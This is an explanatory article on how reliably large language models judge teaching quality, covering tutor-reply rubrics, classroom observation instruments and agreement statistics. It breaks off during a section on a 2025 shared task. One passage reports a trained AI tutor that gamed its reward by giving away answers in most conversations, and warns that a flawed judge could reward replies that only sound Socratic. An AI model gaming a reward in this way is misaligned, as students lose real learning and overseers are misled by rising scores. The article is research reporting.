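# How reliably can large language models judge the quality of teaching?

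## What does a language model do when it judges teaching?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or further trained to score text against stated criteria. In education, it scores examples of teaching, such as an AI tutor's reply to a pupil, a lesson transcript, an answer on a course forum, or a plan for a science unit. The judge returns a score, often with a sentence or two of reasons.

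Researchers use LLM judges partly because direct evidence of learning is scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on LLM tutoring. Of these, 77 assessed teaching quality, and only 10 measured whether human students learned anything. The others relied on stand-ins such as human ratings, simulated students and LLM judges.

### When a correct answer is poor teaching

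Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) trained the annotators for *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* on a short exchange about simple expressions. The tutor asks what 5 times 6 is, the student answers 50, and the tutor must decide what to write next.

One possible reply is "No, 5 times 6 is 30." This is correct, but the student can copy down the answer and carry on, and the tutor doesn't find out why they said 50. In the training material, the tutor gives a hint instead, saying that the answer is not quite right, pointing out that 50 is 5 times 10, and inviting another try. The student can then reason that six fives must be less than ten fives, but still has to work out the answer. This is better tutoring, at least so early in the conversation. After four failed attempts, it might be kinder to give the answer with an explanation. Teaching is hard to score partly because the better reply can depend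 on what has already happened in the conversation.

Pedagogical capability is skill at helping someone learn, as distinct from knowing the subject or solving the problem. A model can have a lot of knowledge but little of this skill. Maurya and colleagues had human annotators assess GPT-4's replies to student mistakes. The annotators found that GPT-4 pinpointed the mistake in 84% of replies but gave away the final answer in about 47%.

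The difference affects how much students learn. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two GPT-4 tutors with high-school students practising maths. One tutor worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that nearly 1,000 students took part, including a control group with no AI. Once the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than students who never had access. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

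Maurya and colleagues score a tutor's reply on eight dimensions, each a separate aspect of teaching. The table applies them to the two replies about 5 times 6. The labels are one reasonable reading, though the training material does give the hint a "yes" for identifying the mistake.

| Dimension | Wanted label | "No, 5 times 6 is 30" | The hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification: does the tutor recognise a mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
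| Mistake location: does the reply point to the actual mistake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Providing guidance: is there correct, relevant help? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Actionability: is the student's next step clear? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coherence with what the student said | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Encouraging | Neutral | Encouraging, or perhaps neutral |
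| Human-likeness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two replies are much the same on five of the eight rows. A judge that attended mainly to fluency, correctness and politeness would find little difference between them.

Teaching quality is a construct, meaning that people can't observe it directly and must infer it from evidence. The eight dimensions split this judgment into smaller ones, but each still requires inference. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) describes the classroom as an especially noisy case, because an observer has to work from unstructured talk and because student learning, the real objective, only shows up later.

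### Inside one judge call

Maurya and colleagues published the prompt they gave their two judges, both models from 2024. One was Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for evaluation, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model. Suppose a judge is rating the hint on the guidance dimension.

The prompt begins by giving the model the role of a critic who must assign one clear, objective score on specific criteria. The next part is an instruction to write one sentence of feedback and then a whole number from 1 to 3, in a fixed format that lets a script extract the number. The model also receives the conversation so far, which ends with the student's 50, then the definition of the dimension and the rubric, which describes what earns each score. For the guidance dimension, a 1 means correct help that is relevant to the mistake, a 2 means help that is incomplete or partly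 or wholly wrong, and a 3 means no help. The tutor's reply is at the end of the prompt.

The model then continues the text. A sensible output would be a sentence noting that the tutor contrasts 5 × 6 with 5 × 10 without revealing the product, followed by a 1.

That is one label and one rationale for one dimension of one reply. Maurya and colleagues' benchmark has 1,596 replies, so judging them all on all eight dimensions takes 12,768 labels. On most dimensions of this rubric, 1 is the good score, but on the dimension for revealing the answer, the desired label is 3. A model that followed the common assumption that higher is better would get many of the labels backwards.

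Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, tried three prompts with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on stretches of lesson transcript. The simplest prompt contained the transcript and a short description of the dimension being scored, and asked for only a number. The second added a line on what low, middle and high scores look like. The third asked the model to reason step by step before giving its rating. A model writes its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on what precedes it, so in principle its reasons can influence a score only if they are written before it. Whether written before or after the score, the reasons are not a dependable record of how the model arrived at it.

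### Lessons, forum answers and lesson plans

CLASS, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System, is the most general instrument for whole classrooms. It covers three domains, emotional support, classroom organisation and instructional support, each with several dimensions, such as positive climate, behaviour management and instructional dialogue. Teachstone, which publishes CLASS, uses trained and certified observers to assign scores from 1 to 7. In the data Wang and Demszky used, each score covers 15 minutes of teaching. For behaviour management, a 1 or 2 means roughly that the teacher sets no clear rules and reacts to trouble after it starts, while a 6 or 7 means that the teacher sets clear expectations and monitors steadily, and that students comply.

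Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) is narrower. Raters score 7.5-minute segments of a maths lesson from 1 to 3 on things like the teacher's explanations, the handling of student errors and the students' own reasoning. A segment scores 3 for explanations only if explaining why something works is a focus of the segment and not just a passing remark. MQI also has dimensions for faults, such as imprecise mathematical language, on which 3 is the worst score.

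Studies in this field often use one dataset scored with both instruments, which Demszky and Hill describe in *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022). It holds 1,660 transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons from four US school districts, recorded between 2010 and 2013. Expert raters, meaning people with teaching expertise or certified training in the rubric, scored the lessons on CLASS and MQI. The dataset also includes value-added measures, which are statistical estimates of how much each teacher raised students' test scores beyond what was expected. According to Hardy and Kim, 63 raters scored MQI and 19 scored CLASS. These raters watched the lessons on video. An LLM judge working from the transcript has only the words, which don't record the nonverbal warmth that CLASS includes in its definition of positive climate.

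*Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of help that a virtual teaching assistant might give in a forum reply, from clearing up a confusion to getting students to build on one another's ideas. The reply is scored 0, 1, 2 or "not applicable" on each level. In one sample post, a student wonders why Social Security benefits, once fully excluded from taxable income, can now be up to 85% taxable. A reply that correctly gives the dates and percentages of the change scores 0 for higher-order thinking. To score 2, it must also ask the student a real question, such as why lawmakers taxed only higher-income recipients. The judge (GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini in the prompted versions) receives the post, the reply, the discussion topic, the course information and the rubric for one level.

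Language models can also judge teaching materials before any student has seen them. EQuIP (Educators Evaluating the Quality of Instructional Products) is a rubric for checking science units against the Next Generation Science Standards, which most US states have adopted or adapted. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the rubric's nine items. They prompted each model to act as a professional school teacher and produce a table giving each item a score from 0 to 3, evidence from the materials and a suggested improvement. In their sample output, a lesson on building balanced sculptures scores 2 for relevance and authenticity, and the suggested improvement is to have the class look at public sculptures in students' own neighbourhoods.

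The human scorers vary as much as the materials do. The study by He and colleagues used two experts in science education. Li and colleagues' two annotators were graduate students in education. The four annotators for the tutor taxonomy had postgraduate degrees in computer science, and the study did not require teaching experience.

### Visible moves and interpretation

Whether the tutor revealed the answer is a low-inference judgement, since the rater only has to notice whether something visible happened. For the student who said 50, searching the reply for "30", the correct answer, is nearly enough to decide.

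Whether the guidance was apt is harder to judge, even in an exchange this small. The hint is meant for a student who confused 5 × 6 with 5 × 10, which may be how this student got 50. But the student may equally have guessed, hit the wrong key, or never understood multiplication as repeated addition, and the same hint would suit some of these students better than others. This is a high-inference judgement, meaning one that requires interpreting what happened, usually by combining several pieces of evidence.

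Most dimensions lie somewhere between these two. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places the MQI dimension for mathematical language near the easy end, because a good list of mathematical terms captures much of it. Scoring how a teacher deals with student errors is harder, because the rater must decide whether the teacher got to the root of a misunderstanding or only corrected the procedure. CLASS scores also draw on visible behaviours. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) lists open-ended questions among the signs of good language teaching, but counting them is not enough to produce a CLASS score.

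Particular words and phrases are a limited guide to teaching quality. Xu and colleagues studied short simulated lessons in which trainee teachers were meant to think aloud in a way pupils could imitate. Phrases such as "think about" and "figure out" were typical of the better-rated sessions, but the seemingly similar "lets think" and "to find" were typical of the poorly rated ones. Hardy and Kim raise a related concern that LLMs may reproduce the language of good pedagogy without tracking the parts of teaching that help children learn.

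### What people do with the scores

People usually use language models to judge teaching because they want to save money and time. Trained observers are expensive, and teachers who depend on them get feedback late and infrequently. How much harm a model's bad judgments do depends on how they are used.

Language models can be used as judges to rank tutors. *CSTutorBench* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to compare 11 models as tutors for block-based programming, and a school might choose a tutor from such a list. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) lets users make their own comparisons, scored by GPT-5 or Prometheus. Favoring long replies would distort a ranking by moving some tutors up and others down, while leniency, a tendency to score higher than expert raters do, need not distort it if every tutor benefits equally.

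Feedback to teachers is the opposite case, because a teacher sees only their own scores, and even perfectly uniform leniency would hide the lessons that need work. Wang and Demszky studied whether a model could supplement human coaching, which most teachers cannot get regularly. In that role, feedback based on a misread transcript could lead a teacher to drop something that was going well. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) gives scalability and speed as the attractions of using an LLM to judge lesson materials, but errors matter there too, since a weak plan with a high score can end up in many classrooms.

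The most demanding use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read a whole tutoring conversation and award one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity. In *PEARL* (2026), the judge also receives the reference solution and a description of the student's understanding.

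Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, show how much can hang on the judge. Their tutor, a 7-billion-parameter model, practised on a simulated student, and each conversation earned

reward = s + λ(p − 1)

Here s is the share of the student's final answers that are correct after the conversation, p is 1 if every judge verdict is "accept" and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty for a rejection. The judge, again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, checked each conversation twice for leaked answers and twice for helpfulness. With λ at 0, only solving counted, and the trained tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points. But according to a separate model's count (Gemma3-27B), the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and a student who has just been told the answer gets it right. With λ at 1.5, the tutor gave away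 the solution in 5.4% of conversations and raised the success rate by 21.2 points.

If the judge accepted everything, p would always be 1, the penalty would vanish, and training would again produce the λ = 0 tutor, which hands out answers. A judge with a subtler flaw, such as favouring replies that merely sound Socratic, could be worse, because training would steer the tutor towards those replies while the tutor's scores rose.

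## How is a judge's reliability measured, and how can the figures mislead?

When researchers call an LLM judge reliable, they may mean any of three things. Repeatability is how consistently the judge scores the same text on repeated runs. Agreement is how closely the scores of two raters, such as the judge and a teacher, match on the same items. Validity is how well the scores measure the quality researchers want to measure.

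### Steady scores and shared mistakes

A judge that gave every lesson a 4 would be perfectly repeatable, but its scores wouldn't show which lessons were better. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in two small open models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Nine people scored 300 answers to general questions from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA's three scores were identical for 97.3% of the answers, but their correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Qwen's figures were 92.3% and 0.340. Disagreement among the human scorers can't explain these low correlations, because the correlation between one person's scores and another's averaged 0.967.

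Repeatability also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so getting the same score twice is to be expected. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

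Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026 by having them pick the better of two replies at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B, from 2025, had the highest repeatability, at 0.992, but also the worst position bias, meaning that its choice depended heavily on which reply came first. Repeating the test in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

Agreement can also be high when validity is low. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who take "student engagement" to mean raising hands. They could agree on every lesson and still overlook a quiet student who is following closely. A judge that matched these raters perfectly would make the same mistake.

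A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four qualities. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were consistently rating something else rather than answering at random. A stronger judge might not have agreed with them more, because going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 32B one raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left agreement with the crowdworkers near zero.

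Nobody seems to have run the same test on teaching, but the risk is clear because the human raters in different studies range from certified CLASS observers to computer science graduates.

### Two observers and one teacher

The usual statistics are easiest to compare on a single set of scores. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) includes a set in which two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items, such as whether the teacher "ensures a relaxed atmosphere", from 1 (weak) to 4 (strong). The observers gave the same score on 27 items. On the other eight, the first observer scored the teacher one point higher, giving a 4 where the second gave a 3 on seven items and a 3 where the second gave a 2 on one.

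Percent agreement is 27 out of 35, or 77%. Some of that is luck, because two people who both hand out a lot of 3s will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater gave each score as often as they really did but assigned the scores to items at random. The first observer gave a 3 to 18 items and the second to 24, so by chance they would both give a 3 to about 35% of items. With the other scores included, Pe is 0.41 and kappa is 0.61. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

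Plain kappa makes no distinction between a near miss and a 4 against a 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa does:

κq = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A two-point gap now counts four times as much as a one-point gap, and a three-point gap nine times as much. All eight disagreements here are one-point gaps, so the figure rises to 0.77.

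Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from all the raters' scores combined. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits projects in which each rater sees only some of the lessons. Its value depends on how the researcher weights disagreements. For the two observers, alpha is 0.77 with squared differences and 0.60 if every disagreement counts the same.

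Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's is

r = s₁₂ / (s₁s₂)

where s₁₂ is the covariance of the two raters' scores and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. It is 0.83 here. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, and comes to 0.78. Kendall's tau compares the items two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. T₁ is the number of pairs that the first rater tied, and T₂ is the number that the second rater tied. For the two observers, tau is 0.75. Tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation, and the same data can easily give a tau of 0.4 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.6.

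The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters. There are several versions. The one that de Raadt and colleagues use, ICC(3,1), is for two raters

ICC = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

which gives 0.81. It ignores a constant gap between the raters, whereas another common version, ICC(2,1), counts the gap as disagreement.

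The same 35 pairs of scores therefore yield values from 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the coefficient. De Raadt and colleagues argue that the choice of coefficient often matters less than this range suggests, because quadratic kappa and the correlations usually led to the same conclusion on their data. But most of their human raters gave scores with similar averages and spreads, and we can't assume that a language model's scores will match human scores in the same way.

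### What counts as a high figure

Researchers often judge reliability by fixed thresholds. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cites the convention that an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good. In *Exploring Differences in Measurement and Reporting of Classroom Observation Inter-Rater Reliability* (2018), Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones searched for the origin of the popular cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8. They found no agreed account, and suspect that the cutoffs spread partly by mistake.

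A better comparison is the human baseline, the agreement between human raters on the same items. A judge's kappa of 0.5 is poor if teachers reach 0.8 with one another but impressive if they reach only 0.4. Thomas and colleagues point out that one experienced educator may see a hint as good support while another thinks it gives away the answer, and both may be reasonable.

The comparison has to be like for like, because averaging several people's scores cancels some of their individual errors. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k such raters has

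Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In Narayanan's data, a single expert's coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.56, and the average of three experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.79. When a judge is compared with the three-expert average but one expert is compared with another, the judge's correlation may look "better than human" only because the average is much less noisy. Tests avoid this problem if they hold out one human and compare both that person and the judge with the remaining raters.

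Even the average rating contains some noise, so the highest correlation a judge could expect with it is about the square root of its reliability, which is 0.89 for those three experts.

### When most of the labels are "Yes"

Suppose human raters labelled 100 tutor replies for whether they offer useful guidance. They chose "Yes" for 78, "To some extent" for 11 and "No" for 11. A judge that answers "Yes" every time has an accuracy of 0.78. Its kappa is 0, because the agreement expected by chance is also 0.78.

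Macro-F1 exposes this judge too. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. The always-"Yes" judge has an F1 of 0.88 on "Yes" and 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is about 0.29. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, instead uses weighted F1, in which common labels count for more. The always-"Yes" judge would get a respectable-looking 0.68 on that measure, so readers need to check which F1 a study reports.

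A second, hypothetical judge correctly labels 60 of the 78 "Yes" replies and 8 of the 11 in each of the other groups. It uses "Yes" 64 times and the other labels 18 times each. Its accuracy is 0.76, slightly lower than that of the judge that reads nothing, but its kappa is 0.48 and its macro-F1 is 0.65. The second judge is clearly the better choice for finding weak replies.

Real rubrics produce the same pattern. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash checked students' chemistry answers against lists of criteria. On one criterion, which was met in 93.1% of cases, the judge had high accuracy but a kappa of about 0.

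A kappa near zero doesn't prove that a judge can't recognize quality, because the sample may contain too few unusual cases to tell. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on legal reasoning, reports two annotators who gave identical scores on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than a point, yet their kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if both gave a 5 on 22 items, the first gave a 4 and the second a 5 on four, and the reverse happened on two. On another dimension both annotators gave a 5 every time, which makes kappa undefined (zero divided by zero). For this sort of reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. A full count of the labels each rater used would be better still.

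Raw agreement and kappa are only comparable if they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie. If chance agreement were about one third, as they assume, 85% raw agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Chance agreement therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the missing ties probably explain much of it.

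### Pooling the dimensions

Here a human observer and a model score four lessons on each of three dimensions, from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| Dimension | Human scores | Model scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive climate | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 6, 7 | 0 |
| Behaviour management | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Instructional dialogue | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0 |

The human judged the first two lessons better than the other two on positive climate. The model gave each pair one 7 and one 6, so its scores don't show which lessons had the better climate. The same is true of the other two dimensions.

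But if a researcher pools all twelve pairs of scores, quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.94. The average squared difference between human and model scores is only 0.5, while the difference expected by chance is 8.94, because shuffling the scores would often pair a 7 with a 1. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/8.94. Nearly all of this agreement comes from the tendency of climate scores to be high and dialogue scores to be low, which anyone could learn from a table of past averages. A judge that gave every lesson 7 for climate, 5 for behaviour and 2 for dialogue, without reading any transcripts, would also get 0.94.

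This may have happened in Fong, Xiang and colleagues' *I Code or AI Code* (2026). GPT-5 scored Hong Kong kindergarten sessions in August 2025 with a weighted kappa of 0.681, apparently pooled over ten dimensions, but correlations within individual dimensions ranged from 0.03 to 0.44.

Pooling scores from different tutors can also mislead. If a test set mixes replies from a very good tutor and a very bad one, a judge can get a high overall correlation by telling the two tutors apart, even if it can't tell a tutor's better replies from its worse ones. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) describes the alternatives for judges of machine-written text. Researchers can correlate all the scores at once, correlate the systems' scores within each input and average the results, or correlate the scores within each system and average those. The choice changed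 which automatic measures ranked highest. For teaching scores, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating agreement separately for each dimension, and where possible within each tutor or subject, before taking any average. Variance decomposition, which splits the variation in scores by source, is a more formal way to do this.

### When nearly every lesson scores 6 or 7

Pooling widens the range of scores and raises the figures. A narrow range lowers them, which statisticians call restricted range.

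Suppose each rater's score is the lesson's true quality plus an error of their own, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation to expect between two such raters is

r = V / (V + 0.25)

where V is the variance of true quality across the lessons. If the lessons vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, r is 0.90. If nearly all of them deserve a 6 or a 7, and the standard deviation is 0.4, r falls to 0.39. The raters are just as careful in both cases. There is simply less for them to detect.

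When almost every lesson scores well on a dimension, a low correlation is weak evidence against a judge and no evidence for it. A small average error doesn't show that the judge is reliable either, since giving every lesson a 6.5 would also produce small errors. A useful test needs lessons that differ in quality, but a researcher who picks only superb and dreadful ones will get an excellent correlation that won't hold up in an ordinary school.

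Agreement can also vary with the level of performance being rated. Zepeda and Jimenez had 42 principals and assistant principals in a US school district rate videos of four teachers who ranged from weak to strong. They concluded that an overall coefficient can look adequate even when agreement is unstable across performance levels. A judge meant to identify teachers who need help should therefore be tested separately on weak lessons.

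### The right order at the wrong level

If a judge scores every lesson one point higher than the expert, its Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the expert are all 1, but its exact agreement is zero. This error is constant bias, or leniency when the scores are too high. If there is a pass mark, a lenient judge will pass lessons that should fail. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, checks agreement on pass or fail separately.

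Signed bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human's, and mean absolute error is the average size of the gap in either direction. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B had a signed bias of +23 points out of 100 and a mean absolute error of about 28. Subtracting 23 from every score would remove the leniency but leave the correlation at 0.275, so the judge would still be bad at telling good answers from poor ones.

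Comparing coefficients can also show how two raters differ. De Raadt and colleagues show that quadratic kappa is never higher than ICC(3,1), which is never higher than Pearson's correlation. If kappa is lower than ICC(3,1), the raters have different averages, and if ICC(3,1) is lower than Pearson's correlation, one rater's scores are more spread out. For example, if a judge's and an expert's scores both have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge always scores one point higher, Pearson's correlation and ICC(3,1) are both 1, while quadratic kappa is about 0.67.

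Percent agreement and unweighted kappa don't measure how far apart raters are when they disagree. Wilhelm and colleagues simulated two observers who scored 100 classrooms from 0 to 4 and gave the same score 60% of the time. When the remaining scores differed by one point, kappa was 0.46 and Spearman's correlation was 0.83. When they differed by two points, kappa was almost the same, at 0.47, but Spearman's correlation was only 0.31.

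They then checked how much these errors would weaken the correlation between teaching scores and student achievement, which they had set at about 0.40. It fell to 0.38 both with 60% agreement and one-point errors and with 90% agreement and two-point errors. On this evidence, a judge that is often slightly off may be as useful to a researcher as one that is usually exact and occasionally far off.

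### Averages over a few systems

Many papers validate a judge by correlating its average score for each AI system with the average score from people. In *FindLink* (2026), which deals with connections between scientific findings, this correlation was 0.958 across 12 systems. But the human reviewers gave one of those systems, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25. A developer relying only on the judge would have badly underestimated that model.

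Average scores usually agree better than single scores because random errors cancel. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour with ratings from a group of LLM judges. For single samples, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each model raised the correlations substantially, though agreement on deference stayed poor.

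If the aim is to rank tutors, averaging is a legitimate gain, and a judge with mediocre item-level agreement may be good enough. But it isn't reliable enough for a teacher who wants to know about one particular lesson, or for training, where the reward depends on the score of each conversation. Averaging also cancels only random errors. If a judge is biased towards one tutor's style, averaging over more of that tutor's replies gives a more precise score that is still too high.

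Correlations over a few averages can also change sharply when some of the averages are left out. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to mark other models' open-ended answers to Japan's national school tests. The models' accuracy according to GPT-4o correlated with their accuracy according to two people at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in maths and about zero in Japanese. When the researchers left out the open-weight models, the correlation was 0.93 in science and −0.60 in Japanese.

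The choice of systems can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, warns that adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. A school choosing between two good tutors needs a judge that can.

### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic | What it can hide |
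|---|---|---|
| Does the judge give the same score twice? | Share of identical scores over repeated runs | Scores that are steadily wrong |
| How often do judge and human give the same score? | Percent agreement | Luck, when one score dominates |
| Do they match more often than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa | The size of the disagreements |
| Are the disagreements small or large? | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Failure within each dimension, if pooled |
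| Do several raters agree when some scores are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha | A mistake that all the raters share |
| How much of the variation comes from the lessons, not the raters? | Intraclass correlation | Constant bias, in some versions |
| Do the scores rise and fall together? | Pearson correlation | Constant bias |
| Do judge and human put lessons in the same order? | Spearman correlation or Kendall's tau | Constant bias and the size of the gaps |
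| Does the judge find the rare labels? | Macro-F1 | How few examples of them there were |
| Is the judge lenient or harsh? | Signed bias | Large errors in both directions that cancel |
| How far off is a typical score? | Mean absolute error | Inability to tell lessons apart, if the range is narrow |
| Does the judge rank tutors as people do? | Rank correlation over tutor averages | Errors on single replies |
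| Do high scores go to teaching that helps students learn? | None of these | |

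## Can models judge a tutor's reply to a student's mistake?

Most of the evidence on single tutor replies comes from one research group's data. MRBench, which Maurya and colleagues released in December 2024, contains 192 short maths dialogues that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. Sixty come from Bridge, a collection of real chats between tutors and primary-school pupils. The other 132 come from MathDial, in which human tutors talked to a language model playing the student. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next message for every dialogue. Including the human tutors' replies, the dataset has 1,596 replies.

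Four computer science graduates labelled the replies on the eight dimensions, mostly with "Yes", "To some extent" or "No". Pairs of annotators independently labelled the replies to 40 of the dialogues, and their average kappa was 0.71, which is good for a task that involves this much interpretation. Maurya and colleagues didn't require the annotators to have taught, arguing that anyone who understands middle-school maths can judge a reply as a student would. That argument is reasonable for judging whether a tutor pointed out a mistake, but weaker for judging whether a hint was the right one.

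### The first judges seemed to get it backwards

Maurya and colleagues compared the scores of their two 2024 judges, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, with the human labels. For each judge, they calculated 72 Pearson correlations, one for each of the nine tutors (the seven models, expert humans and novice humans) on each of the eight dimensions. Of these, 54 were negative for Prometheus 2 and 55 for Llama. The lowest was −0.80, for Llama's scores for the guidance that novice tutors gave.

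The paper concludes that the judges were unreliable and suggests that neither had seen enough material about teaching, though it warns that the experiment used only one prompt and two models. But a judge that doesn't understand teaching should have correlations near zero. If two sets of scores for 192 replies are unrelated, their correlation will be within 0.14 of zero about 95% of the time. Prometheus 2's correlation on mistake identification was −0.67 for the replies of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. To be wrong that consistently, a judge has to detect the quality but score it in reverse.

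A likely explanation is that one of the scales was reversed. The prompt told the judges to write 1 for "Yes" and 3 for "No". If the researchers numbered the human labels in the other direction, with "Yes" highest, a judge that agreed perfectly with the human labels would have a correlation of −1. The paper doesn't give the numbers used for the human labels, so this is an inference, but other evidence fits it.

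The strongest negative correlations are for tutors whose replies varied a lot in quality. According to the annotators, Phi-3 identified the mistake in only 29% of its replies, and Prometheus 2's correlations for Phi-3 were between −0.33 and −0.67 on every dimension except human-likeness. Llama-3.1-405B identified the mistake in 94% of its replies, which left little variation to detect, and its correlations were all between −0.13 and 0.11. A judge that had some ability to tell good replies from bad ones, but applied the scale in reverse, would produce this pattern.

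In a later test, *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) ran Prometheus 2 on similar replies and compared labels instead of numbers. The judge's labels for mistake identification matched the humans' 58% of the time. If it had swapped "Yes" and "No", it could have matched them only on the "To some extent" replies, which were about 9% of that set. This also suggests that the judge didn't swap the labels in the earlier test, but it isn't proof, because the prompt may have been different.

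The scores for revealing the answer suggest that the reversal came from a mix-up in the analysis, rather than from judges that ignored the rubric and habitually gave good replies high numbers. On that dimension 3 is the good score, so such judges should have produced positive correlations, but all 18, nine for each judge, were negative. However, judges that treated giving the answer as good teaching could have produced the same result.

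Even if every sign were reversed, Prometheus 2's correlations on the seven dimensions other than human-likeness would average only about 0.19, too low for a good judge. So the experiment is fair evidence that two small models from 2024 were poor judges with one particular prompt, but not good evidence that language models mistake good teaching for bad.

This matters because researchers still rely on the negative figures. Li and colleagues followed them up in their study of forum replies. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) cites them as a sign that LLM judges are unreliable on fine-grained dimensions.

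### What fifty teams managed

The MRBench group then helped set up a competition on this problem, the BEA 2025 shared task, named after a workshop on language technology for education. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 teams took part. The organisers released 300 dialogues with 2,476 labelled replies, and the teams built systems to predict the labels of 1,547 replies to another 191 dialogues.

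Four tracks covered mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. In the fifth, teams had to identify which tutor had written each reply. Some teams prompted large models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many fine-tuned smaller models, meaning they trained them further on the labelled replies.

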